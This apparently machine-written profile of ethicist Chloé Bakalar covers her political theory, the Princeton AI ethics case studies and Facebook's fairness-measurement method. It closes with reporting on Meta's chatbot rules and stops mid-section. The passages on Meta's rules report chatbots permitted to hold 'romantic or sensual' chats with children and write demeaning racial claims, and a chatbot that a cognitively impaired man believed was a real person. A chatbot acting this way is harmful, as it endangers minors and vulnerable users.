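# Chloé Bakalar: from political theory to AI ethics at Meta and OpenAI

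## How did a political theorist come to work on AI?

Chloé Bakalar is a political theorist who studied at New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, held research posts at Princeton University, and taught political science at Temple University from 2018 to 2024. In May 2019 she joined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, and became its chief ethicist. She moved to OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

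Some online biographies still wrongly place her at Meta. Her Princeton University staff profile, *Chloé Bakalar*, and a speaker biography from Health Evolution both list her as "Chief Ethicist, Meta". Princeton University's *Doing Good Well*, the notice for a talk she gave in September 2025, places her at OpenAI in its biography but further down introduces a speaker "from Meta".

Bakalar earned her PhD at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other mistake is to place it at Princeton. Penn's record of her dissertation, *Small Talk*, lists the political scientist Rogers M. Smith as supervisor, and her profiles at Princeton and Temple University also list the Penn doctorate. She did postdoctoral research at Princeton, and her best-known academic work on AI also comes from there, so the mix-up is easy to understand.

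The terms "AI ethics" and "applied ethics" recur in Bakalar's job titles and in her own account of her work. AI ethics is the study of which values AI systems should serve and how to build and use them accordingly. Applied ethics is moral reasoning about particular practical decisions, such as whether and how to release a product. The two overlap. AI ethics includes the general question of whether software should ever steer patients towards healthier habits. Deciding whether one hospital should switch on such a feature next month, given what it knows about its patients, is applied ethics. At a public discussion at Swarthmore College in April 2026, Bakalar called her own work "very applied, practical ethics", according to The Swarthmore Phoenix's *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2026).

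### Everyday talk and citizenship

She came to technology through free speech. She told the Swarthmore audience that she had started out wondering how the ways people communicate, and the tools they use, "make us better or worse people". Her dissertation, *Small Talk: The Socialities of Speech in Modern Democratic Life*, develops that question into a theory of what she calls social speech, meaning everyday talk and its effects on democratic citizenship.

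In Bakalar's view, political theorists have written a great deal about speech but have looked almost entirely at public, political speech. Deliberative democrats study reasoned public discussion because they hold that legitimate decisions grow out of it, and Anglo-American legal theorists have a similar focus. Both groups largely overlook talk at the dinner table, at work or in a chat group, although it takes up a large part of any citizen's life. Bakalar goes back to John Milton and John Stuart Mill, the classic defenders of free political speech, and argues that an older theory of social speech can be recovered from their work.

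Building on this, she describes four ways everyday talk can affect a democracy. It forms character traits that make people better or worse citizens. It builds trust from shared interests and hopes. It teaches people their political culture. And it creates the emotional ties that determine whom they consider part of their political community.

Online talk can push each of these in either direction, even when nobody mentions politics. People who trade advice about plumbers and schools in a neighbourhood group on a social network (the example is not Bakalar's) may come to trust neighbours they would never have met, including some who vote differently. If the same people regularly mock new arrivals, they practise contempt and come to count fewer people as "we".

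Bakalar tests the theory on internet speech, speech in "safe spaces", and hate speech in social settings. She concludes that these cases "prove" that social speech affects citizenship and political outcomes. "Prove" is a strong word for three cases, which can show the four mechanisms at work but not how large the effects are or how often the good ones outweigh the bad. A policymaker would want to know both, and Bakalar argues that political theory should inform public policies that encourage everyday talk that is useful to democracy and discourage talk that is harmful.

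In the United States, that proposal conflicts with the First Amendment, which leaves the government little room to discourage lawful conversation but does not bind private companies in the same way. A social media company decides which remarks people see first and which to remove, and those remarks are mostly social speech in Bakalar's sense. The dissertation's abstract does not draw this connection, so it is an inference, but it helps explain why a theorist of small talk and a social media company might have had common interests.

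At Temple she was turning the dissertation into a book, *Small Talk: The Impact of Social Speech on Liberal Democratic Citizenship*, which Temple University listed as in development. She seems not to have published it. The biography for her Princeton talk in September 2025 describes her research at some length but mentions no book.

### The Princeton Dialogues

Bakalar was a postdoctoral associate in values and public policy at Princeton, with appointments at three centres: the University Center for Human Values, the Center for the Study of Democratic Politics, and the Center for Information Technology Policy. Temple places the postdoctoral post at the first two and lists her as a senior research specialist at the third. These appointments meant that Bakalar, a scholar of free speech, worked near computer scientists who worried about their field's effects on society.

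The Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, a joint project of the human values and information technology centres, grew out of this. The project held its first workshop in the autumn of 2017 and a public conference in March 2018, and smaller workshops covered criminal justice and the lessons of bioethics. It aimed to produce what Explore AI Ethics' *Curriculum* (2018) calls "intellectual reasoning tools" for practitioners and policymakers.

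In Princeton University's *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019), Melissa Lane, who directed the human values centre, gives a good reason why engineers would need political theorists for that. Lane observes that philosophers have always known that fairness can mean several things, but have seldom had to choose one meaning and write it into an algorithm. The designers of software that helps judges decide on bail do have to choose. They can copy the pattern of past human decisions, including the biases, or they can aim for something fairer, in which case they have to decide what "fairer" means.

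Later biographies call Bakalar a co-founder of the Dialogues. In its 2019 account, Princeton does not use that word but credits her and Bendert Zevenbergen, then visiting research fellows at the technology centre, with "key roles" in coordinating and writing the project's case studies. The two descriptions are compatible, and the case studies are the part of her contribution that anyone can still read. The project also brought her into contact with industry well before Facebook hired her. She told the Swarthmore audience that it was meant to "create a pipeline between industry and academia", and its scholars dealt directly with technology companies.

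Princeton released the first four case studies in May 2018, free for anyone to use. They are in effect short stories of five to ten pages, with questions at intervals. Princeton University's *Case Study Methodology* sets out the rules for writing them. Each story fictionalises a technology that already exists, which keeps the writers from sensationalising. The point of view moves between the people involved, so that readers look for the circumstances and incentives behind a clash of values instead of just hunting for "bad actors". This is a sensible way to get engineers to join the discussion, but readers trained on stories in which the developers mean well get little practice in dealing with greed or negligence.

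### An app called Charlie

The first of the four, Princeton University's *Automated Health Care App* (2018), illustrates the method with a story about type 2 diabetes. The patients in the story have to test their blood several times a day and calculate insulin doses from their blood sugar, the food they expect to eat and the exercise they plan to do. Many get the calculations wrong, and many give up. The disease is most common among people on low incomes and American Indian, Black and Hispanic patients.

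Researchers at a fictional university hospital and computer scientists build Charlie, an app that measures blood sugar through a smartwatch and calculates the insulin dose. Patients still inject themselves. Charlie has two features that similar devices lack. It feeds users' data back into its algorithms to improve the advice, and it includes a forum where users can read about new research and support each other. An algorithm puts the newest material at the top, and language software searches the conversations for more information about each user. The hospital's ethics board approves all this with little difficulty. It decides not to assess the forum separately, although it notes some precedent for doing so.

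In the first trial, Charlie's users follow medical advice more closely than the control group and have lower blood sugar and better mental health. But patients from racial minorities benefit less than white patients. On the forum, users begin to gang up on each other, some leave, and others withdraw into like-minded groups.

So the developers form a "Benevolence Team", which makes three changes:

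- **Better data and special attention.** The team starts using data that represent minorities properly. It also predicts which users are likely to ignore medical advice. Such users, it notices, have often read articles that deny a link between obesity and diabetes, or articles about disagreements among scientists. The team decides to flood them with material tying diabetes to lifestyle and to show them less of the disagreement.
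- **New rules for the forum.** The algorithm now favours what most users accept, and it also tailors what each person sees to his or her profile.
- **Experiments.** The team tests standard treatments against each other with a "multi-armed bandit", a method for learning while acting. Suppose treatment A has helped 60 out of 100 similar patients and treatment B 5 out of 10. A looks better, but ten patients are too few to tell, and an app that always picks the current favourite will never find out. A bandit algorithm deliberately gives B to some people, then leans towards whichever treatment does better as results come in. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

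The team tells the research subjects nothing specific about this. Health improves again, this time mostly among minority and at-risk users, and the forum becomes livelier and somewhat calmer. Complaints begin after the researchers publish their methods.

That order of events makes the case harder to judge. The people Charlie was built to help are better off, yet some of them are angry. If patients had got sicker, everyone could agree that the team was wrong.

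Civil libertarians object to the paternalism. They argue that users should see all the relevant information and be free to "pursue their own good in their own way", which is nearly a line from Mill's *On Liberty*. The researchers answer that most users liked the personal advice, that it worked, and that people who know how to help have a duty to do so. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because users gave their approval before they knew how the team had chosen what they read. The team also found only a correlation between reading certain articles and ignoring advice. Patients who already distrust doctors may be the ones who seek out such articles, in which case hiding them would achieve little.

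Another complaint comes from users who suspect that they received the apparently worse treatment and feel that the team used them as a means to other people's health. The researchers reply that they tested only well-established treatments, so nobody was ever really at risk, and that everyone benefited enormously. This is a real disagreement about values. More data would not settle it, because a person can accept every fact in the reply and still believe that nobody may enrol a patient in an experiment without asking.

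On the question of consent, the researchers point to the fine print of the original release forms, which gave them wide latitude. They also argue that explaining the algorithms would help nobody, because even they cannot decipher the trained systems. But this evades what users wanted to know, which was how the team had decided who saw what. The team could have told them that without deciphering anything. Bakalar and Zevenbergen make the evasion clear by distinguishing transparency in the narrow sense of open code or terms of service from a richer sense, which means sharing the aims, methods and thinking behind a decision with the people it affects.

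The two writers pose seven questions along the way and more at the end, under the headings of legitimacy, paternalism, transparency, censorship and inequality, but give no verdict. Is user demand enough to justify a feature? Patients trust a doctor without knowing how the doctor's brain works, so is an app any different? Would the same experiments look worse if the team's aim were profit, or if a private company took over Charlie? One of the sharper points is that words like "compliance" and "at-risk" can make patients feel like problems to be solved, and may put off the people the app is for.

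The passages about the forum bring the dissertation to mind. Patients chat about articles, and these chats seem to affect whom they trust and whether they test their blood. When the developers sort posts by newness, popularity or personal fit, they are in effect making policy for social speech.

The other three cases are similar. In Princeton University's *Dynamic Sound Identification* (2018), a voice recognition app labels a transgender woman as male and links to videos from before her transition. Its makers cannot train the app to stop making the error, so they delete the gender labels. In Princeton University's *Optimizing Schools* (2018), a high school gives student data to a company without telling the students or their parents, and the dropout rate falls from nine percent to five. *Law Enforcement Chatbots* is about police work, and Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs* lists the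 case's themes as automation, research ethics and sovereignty.

In 2018, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave Princeton $200,000 for new case studies and workshops with industry. Hwang explained in *AI Initiative Partners with Princeton’s Center for Information Technology Policy* that the grant was needed because companies wrestle with such dilemmas in private and are often reluctant to disclose them, which prevents other practitioners and the public from learning from them. The collection later grew to six cases, including ones on hiring and on data analysis in government. The cases were still in use in 2025, when *Assignment 02*, for a computer science course at Pomona College, required pairs of students to choose one and answer its questions.

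### From Temple to Facebook

Bakalar became an assistant professor at Temple in 2018 and taught constitutional law, modern political thought and a course on freedom of speech there. She stayed connected to Princeton's technology centre as a visiting collaborator. The Financial Times also mentions a position at University College London but gives no title or dates. Neither Temple's profile nor the Princeton biography of September 2025 lists it, so it is unclear where it fits in her career.

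Not long after she started at Temple, Facebook approached her about a new post as an AI ethicist. She was "very skeptical" at first, The Swarthmore Phoenix reports, but she took the job, and for the next five years she was both a professor and a company ethicist.

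## What was Bakalar hired to do at Facebook, and what method came of it?

Bakalar tentatively accepted the post because, as she told the Swarthmore audience in April 2026, it offered "a chance to fix" the problems she saw at the company, or at least to help it do better "at scale".

Bakalar also wanted to do her daily work inside the engineering team, although companies have traditionally treated AI ethics as a research field or a compliance check. The Swarthmore Phoenix quotes her as wanting to be "right on the ground", where her interests and incentives matched those of the people who built the systems and made the decisions. An embedded ethicist can object to a design while it is still easy to change.

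However, an ethicist with the same incentives as other Facebook employees has less reason to press for a change that lowers engagement (how much people click, comment and share). The journalist Karen Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that pay at the company depended on measures of growth and engagement. How Facebook assessed Bakalar's own work is not public.

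Bakalar joined Facebook's Responsible AI team in May 2019. The company had started the team under another name in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of users. The team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had built much of Facebook's machine learning. According to Hao, the first five members hoped to write guidelines for product teams and eventually to stop AI projects that violated them.

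In July 2020, outside auditors published Facebook's civil rights audit, which describes a mixed team of ethicists, social scientists, policy experts, researchers and engineers. Since December 2019, product teams worried about fairness had been able, but not required, to ask a small group of specialists for advice. They could then carry on alone or keep talking with the specialists.

According to her official biographies, Bakalar had two tasks. One was to identify the ethical issues that Meta's AI products raised and help others understand them. The other, in Princeton University's words, was "designing and operationalizing ethics tooling" for responsible decisions. Health Evolution uses nearly the same wording. Neither Bakalar nor Meta seems to have published these tools, so it is unclear whether they were questionnaires, workshops or software.

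Quiñonero Candela described something similar in *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, an interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent. He said his team was working with ethicists and lawyers on a framework that would give engineers a big menu of questions to consider. He did not say whether Bakalar was one of the ethicists.

His main example was India's 2019 general election. Facebook could not hire enough people to check every post, so a model picked out posts about politics and civic life for human review. If the model overestimated the number of such posts in one language and underestimated it in another, speakers of the second language would get less protection from lies about the election. The team could have aimed for a minimum level of protection for everyone, equal protection, or extra protection for groups that had suffered most from manipulation. It chose equal protection.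 It checked the model by language and region because Facebook had no data on caste or religion and Quiñonero Candela thought it dangerous for a company to hold such data. He said engineers like him should be asking such questions "but not answering" them.

### Sixteen authors and three levels

The team's main publication, which Facebook released on 11 March 2021, follows the same division of labour. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) separates normative questions about what a system should do from empirical questions about what it does.

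The paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically, so Bakalar's first place doesn't indicate her role. Parts of the method are older than her time at Facebook. Co-author Isabel Kloumann brought an early version of the measuring tool to the team when it began, and another co-author, Sam Corbett-Davies, had helped write a 2017 paper that the argument about thresholds draws on. The split between normative and empirical questions more closely resembles Bakalar's own description of her work at Swarthmore, where she spoke of looking at both "the normative questions" and what is feasible, but this doesn't prove that she wrote those passages.

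Bakalar and colleagues look for unfairness at three levels, and their running example is a system that removes bullying from a social network:

- At the **product** level, the company asks whether the product's goals are fair and whose interests come first. Should software delete posts without a human looking at them at all?
- At the **policy** level, it asks whether the written rules are fair. Does an insult count as bullying whoever the target is, or only if it is aimed at certain groups?
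- At the **implementation** level, it asks whether models and human reviewers apply those rules equally well to everyone.

In practice, the method directs each complaint to someone who can act on it. Engineers can repair a model and policy staff can rewrite a narrow rule, but an unfair product may need new goals and a lot of money, which only its leaders can provide. If the model passes every test and users still complain, the fault probably lies in the rules or the product. Most of the paper is about implementation, though, and Bakalar and colleagues leave the details of how a company should settle the normative questions to future work.

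### What a threshold reveals

Any system that makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a false alarm, such as chemotherapy for a patient without cancer. A false negative is a missed case, such as a cancer that nobody treats. Fewer of one usually means more of the other, so somebody has to decide how much worse one is. The cost ratio, c, is the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative. If FP and FN are the numbers of each mistake, then

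cost = FP + c × FN

Now suppose that a doctor ranks patients by risk and treats everyone above some threshold. If the doctor raises the threshold slightly, a few patients just above it go untreated. Let p be the share of them who have cancer. For each such patient, the change avoids 1 − p false positives on average and adds p false negatives, each of which costs c. The total cost is lowest where the gain and the loss cancel out, at 1 − p = c × p. Solving for p gives the best threshold:

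t* = 1/(1 + c)

In the paper's invented example, the doctor judges a missed cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The patients fall into four risk groups:

| Chance of cancer | Women (healthy / with cancer) | Men (healthy / with cancer) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | Don't treat |
| 16% (one in six) | 5 / 1 | 10 / 2 | Don't treat |
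| 25% | 6 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Treat |
| 50% | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | Treat |

Cancer is more common among the women (26%) than among the men (22%), but the threshold is the same for both because it depends only on the cost ratio. The results still look unequal, because the doctor misses two of the nine women with cancer (a false negative rate of 22%) and three of the seven men with cancer (43%).

The rates differ because more of the men with cancer are in the low-risk groups, where they are hard to find. The difference looks like discrimination against men, and the natural remedy is to treat more of them. But if the doctor also treated the men at 16% risk, two more men would have their cancer caught and ten healthy men would get unnecessary chemotherapy. Weighted at four to one, that is a benefit of 8 and a harm of 10, so men would be worse off by the doctor's own standard.

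Different thresholds can still be right. If the cancer killed women faster, a missed case would harm them more, so their threshold should be lower. The gap between the two false negative rates would then grow, even though both groups would be getting the best treatment for them.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio implied by a system's decisions, which is useful because few real systems start from an explicit ratio. If p is the implied threshold, the probability of a true case at which the system starts to act, then c = (1 − p)/p. Suppose a hospital treats women from the 25% group upwards and men from the 16% group upwards. Then c is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for women and about 5 for men, so the hospital is acting as if a missed cancer were worse in a man. It may have a good reason for this, or it may have been overestimating men's risk without noticing.

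The figures 3 and 5 are inexact because, with only four risk groups, the women's treatment fits any ratio from 3 to 5, and the men's any from 5 to 9. The doctor in the first example made the same decisions about women with a ratio of 4. Bakalar and colleagues note that a range of thresholds can lead to the same decisions. This imprecision mostly disappears when scores are continuous, as a model's usually are.

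In medicine both mistakes harm the same patient, but on a social network they harm different people. A spam filter's false positives hurt those who post, and its false negatives hurt those who read. No calculation can determine how much one group should give up for the other. If a company decides that wrongly hiding a post is ten times as bad as letting spam through, c is 0.1 and the filter should act only when the probability of spam is above 91%. Another company could reasonably choose differently. Bakalar and colleagues want the choice to be deliberate and consistent: if a mistake does equal harm whichever group it affects, the implied threshold should be the same for every group.

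### Testing models and people

To test a model against this rule, an analyst has to find the model's implied threshold. The score alone is not enough, because a score of 0.8 does not always mean an 80% chance of bullying. Bakalar and colleagues fit a line through the posts that scored near the cut-off, giving most weight to the closest, and read off its height at the cut-off itself. They call the result the "prevalence at the threshold". Simply taking the share of posts near the cut-off that really were bullying would give too low a figure, because harmless posts vastly outnumber bullying ones and so most posts in that band come from its lower end.

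Suppose a post at the removal threshold has a 60% chance of being bullying if it comes from group A and an 80% chance if it comes from group B (figures invented for illustration). The system then removes A's posts on weaker evidence, and in effect counts a wrongful removal as 1.5 times as bad as a missed case of bullying for A's posts, but four times as bad for B's. That difference is an error unless somebody chose it.

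Human labellers are harder to test, because they give only a yes or a no. Their decisions matter because they both remove posts directly and train the model. The paper uses signal detection theory to test them. The theory dates from the 1940s and 1950s and has been used in fields from military radar to medical diagnosis. It assumes that each post leaves the labeller with an impression of how bad it is, and that the labeller reports every post above some private cut-off. Impressions of harmless posts form one bell curve, and impressions of posts that break the rules form another, centred at a higher level of badness. The distance between the curves, d′, measures how well the labeller can tell the two kinds of post apart, and the position of the cut-off, t, measures how strict the labeller is.

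Experts label a sample of the same posts again, and their answers serve as the truth. The labeller's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) then determine both numbers:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If φ is the share of posts that break the rules, the labeller's cost ratio is

c = ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′)

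In another invented case, 10% of posts from each group break the rules. Labellers wrongly flag 10% of A's harmless posts and miss 20% of its bad ones. For B, the figures are 5% and 30%. The distance d′ is about 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B, so the labellers can judge both groups about equally well. But the implied thresholds are 15% for A and 27% for B, which means the labellers flag A's posts on much less evidence.

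The method can't distinguish difficult posts from careless labelling, because a labeller who cares little about a group and rushes through its posts will also make more mistakes of both kinds. It also relies on the experts. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook’s anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, objected that Facebook's tool assumed a single truth, although labellers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might reasonably disagree about what is accurate.

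*Fairness On The Ground* contains no measurements from Facebook, and every example in it is hypothetical. In a summary published the same day, *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook* (2021), Facebook says that the team used "these and other approaches" on "an initial set" of systems, but it doesn't name any of those systems.

Other sources identify a few uses of Fairness Flow, the company's software for such tests, or of its accompanying guidelines. The civil rights auditors mention the Indian election model and the camera of Portal, a video-calling device. The camera had followed people of some skin tones and genders less well until Facebook tested it on more varied data. Facebook had also tried the tool on its job recommendations by the time it announced the tool in 2018, but did not say whether it had found bias, according to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect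 bias*. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning, but not whether it made any Facebook product fairer.

### The case for equal error rates

Many researchers would instead test whether the system makes mistakes at the same rate in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give a good reason based on incentives. When a model works badly for a disadvantaged group, that group normally bears the burden. Requiring equal error rates shifts the burden to whoever runs the model, and they can reduce it by making the model more accurate.

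Users who have broken no rule also want to know how likely the system is to punish them anyway, which is the false positive rate. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) chose this measure for that reason in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, when they tested a Google system that acts against content that breaks a product's rules. The rate was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for another. They reduced the gaps by changing how they trained the model. Google withheld the product's name and many of the numbers, but these two ratios are more than Facebook published.

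When one group breaks the rules more often than another, an imperfect system cannot be fair to both in every sense. At least one of its false positive rate, its false negative rate and the share of its flags that are correct must differ between the groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice among these measures on how the system is used. Equal false positive rates may matter most when a court decides whom to detain, because each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended.

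Bakalar and colleagues have three replies. First, equal error rates usually require a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more bullying, which in effect treats bullying from that group as less serious. Second, easy cases distort the rates. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" thousands of times lowers its false positive rate, even though no sensible system would have removed those posts. Third, bullies could exploit the rule by flooding the network with crude abuse that the system always catches. Their group's false negative rate would fall, and the system would have to become more lenient towards the group's other posts to restore equality.

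These arguments are strong against *forcing* error rates to be equal, but weaker against looking at them. A model might be able to tell a joke from a threat in English but rarely in a smaller language. If the prevalence at the threshold were the same for both languages, the model would pass the paper's test even though speakers of the smaller language suffered far more mistakes. Hardt and colleagues worry about this situation. Bakalar and colleagues list missing data among the causes of unfairness, but a test that finds no gap gives no one a reason to look for missing data.

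Measuring fairness also depends on accurate labels. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its data record who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a fairness constraint may appear to reduce accuracy when it is actually correcting for bias in the arrest data. A social network has the same problem if its labellers are biased, which is a good reason to test them as well as the model.

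### What the team left alone

Hao's article came out on the same day as the paper. She had spent months interviewing Quiñonero Candela and others, and she mainly criticised the team for working on bias while Facebook's best-known harms, misinformation and political polarisation, were outside its remit. Facebook's ranking models favoured content that kept people engaged, and outrage is good at keeping people engaged. An internal presentation from 2016 had found that 64% of all sign-ups to extremist groups came from the company's recommendations. Hao called the team's work on bias "essentially irrelevant" to such problems.

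Hao traced this focus to September 2018, eight months before Bakalar arrived. Three weeks after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela to ask about bias in the models that moderate content, and bias became the team's priority. In her view, the company preferred to work on bias because doing so helped to prevent regulation, whereas reducing polarisation would have reduced engagement and slowed growth.

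Facebook rejected that account of its motives. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up the team because it was "the right thing to do", and that several specialist teams shared the work on misinformation. Quiñonero Candela said that his team could not study everything. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the article.

Hao's account of the team's remit is the best-supported part of her reporting, because Quiñonero Candela did not dispute it. She also checked a full list of Facebook's other projects and found no team assigned to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Her claims about motives rely more on timing and on former employees, many of them anonymous, and are harder to prove.

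Her question, whether a news feed should maximise engagement at all, is a product-level matter in the paper's terms. Bakalar and colleagues write that unfairness at that level may require a company to rethink a product's goals. But they give no worked example, and any such decision was up to Facebook's leaders.

Hao also describes a dispute over the meaning of fairness. Under the team's guidelines, a fair model will flag more conservative posts if conservatives post more misinformation than liberals, and the reverse if liberals post more. This follows from using one threshold for everyone. Members of Facebook's policy department took fairness to mean that a model must not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher, they once blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason, although it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. They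 demanded that the researchers remove the difference in its effect on the two groups, which would have made the detector useless. By the paper's logic, their definition treats a false claim about vaccines as less harmful when it comes from the side that makes more of them. A spokesperson for the department denied any pattern of such behaviour and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

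Many of these disputes came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, but the tool would not have settled them, because nobody had to use it or follow its guidelines. The civil rights auditors had already urged the company to make such checks mandatory. Three weeks after Hao's article, Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) confirmed that the tool was still optional and said that the company aimed to require full fairness assessments "over time".

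## What did the chief ethicist's approval mean when Meta built chatbots?

Facebook's product teams could ignore the fairness guidelines, so Bakalar and her colleagues had to persuade the teams to follow them. With chatbots, however, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's chief ethicist was among the staff who had approved rules that let the chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Reuters did not name the ethicist. Bakalar held that title during the period, but no published source shows which version or passages of the rules the ethicist reviewed, or whether the ethicist objected to any of them.

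### The title and the team

Biographies from Princeton University and Health Evolution give 2019 as the year Bakalar joined the company. Some accounts also date her title of chief ethicist to that year, but the biographies do not. The earliest dated use of the title seems to be in a post from the 2023 Forbes Healthcare Summit, where Forbes introduced her as "Chief Ethicist, Responsible AI (RAI)". *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn't Replaced* (Pearl, 2026) reproduced the post.

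By then her job included generative AI, which produces text or images. Both biographies credit her with developing Meta's approach to the ethics of generative AI, and Pearl, citing the Financial Times, adds that she established AI ethics policies for Facebook and Instagram. None of these descriptions includes the power to delay or stop a product.

Speaking about generative AI in health care at the summit, Bakalar called the ability "to make people feel heard and understood and seen" immensely important. Companion chatbots, which play a friend or a partner, offer users something similar. In a later analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that Meta's chatbots exploit people's wish to be heard.

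Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest moved to the AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict, which cited The Information. Meta said it would keep investing in "safe and responsible AI development". Its spokesman Jon Carvill said the former members would continue to support such work across the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Meta had already disbanded Responsible Innovation, a separate group that considered the possible downsides of its products, in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

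Meta doesn't seem to have announced where Bakalar went. The Forbes post, which seems to date from December 2023, a few weeks after the break-up, still linked her to Responsible AI. The Princeton biography describes her as working "across the company", which would fit almost any position.

The change put most of the team's specialists where Meta was building its chatbots, which was an advantage for someone who wanted to work beside the engineers. But a specialist who reports to the head of a product has no separate boss to turn to when that product is the problem. It is hard to tell which effect was larger without knowing who reported to whom.

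### The Content Risk Standards

Meta set out its chatbot rules in an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed its contents on 14 August 2025, in a story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

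On the same day, Horwitz also published the story of a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to visit a Meta chatbot he believed was a real person (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

The rules on minors caused the most anger. They allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and compliments on a child's looks, but banned describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write false stories about real people, such as a claim that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added that the story was untrue.

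The standards allowed chatbots to flirt with teenagers but were strict in other areas. They barred chatbots from encouraging users to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that produces troubling material is in a different position from one that lets a user post it. The 2021 fairness method helps explain why. Wrongly refusing a chatbot request does less harm than wrongly removing a Facebook post, because it only disappoints a user rather than silencing them, so the threshold for refusing should be lower. As an invented example, suppose Meta judged it 99 times as bad to let a chatbot flirt with a child as to refuse an adult's harmless request. By the method's threshold formula, the chatbot should refuse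 once the chance that it is talking to a child exceeds 1%. The disputed rules did not involve this uncertainty, because they were about users whom the chatbot should already treat as children.

### Error or policy?

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them. He said the company should never have allowed such conversations and admitted it had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. According to Global News, Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the new version. It had no comment on the examples about race and the British royal.

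Calling the passages "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with their approval by three departments. The people who approved them either overlooked them or noticed them and let them stand. Employees who had worked on the chatbots gave Reuters a different explanation, which Common Dreams quotes. They said the document reflected "the company's emphasis on boosting engagement with its chatbots".

The day after the story appeared, the Republican US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, and Senator Hawley's office (2025) complained that Meta had retracted the passages only after it "got CAUGHT". The Democratic senator Edward Markey (2025), who had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, followed on 8 September. He called it "inexplicable — and unacceptable" that such rules had ever existed, and pointed out that Meta had repeatedly written examples of chatbots talking to children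 even though it claims to bar them from its platforms.

Markey wrote that staff, including the chief ethicist, had reportedly "reviewed and approved" the standards. Reuters, citing the document, had written only that they approved them. The word "reviewed" matters because people can approve 200 pages without reading every example. The ethicist may have read everything, only a summary, or an earlier draft without the passages on children. People can also approve rules as a minimum without liking them, and according to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

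Markey asked Zuckerberg how Meta had produced and approved the document and how examples got into it. The answers could show whether the ethicist ever saw the passages on children, but Meta does not seem to have published them. Bakalar does not seem to have commented publicly on the document either. She joined OpenAI the same month the report came out, and nothing published connects the two.

### Who decided about minors

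In the 2021 paper's terms, the Content Risk Standards were a policy matter, while whether teenagers should have romantic chatbots at all was a product question. Court records contain more about who decided the product question.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won a dispute over including Meta's chatbot records in the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Internal messages became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes an argument that lasted through the first months of 2024, around the time Meta released its companions.

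In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to offering adult users romantic characters under 18, and Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed. According to a message from February, Zuckerberg also believed that Meta should keep adults from romance with underage characters, and that it should block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But he asked for rules that were "less restrictive than proposed" and based on choice and "non-censorship", according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February.

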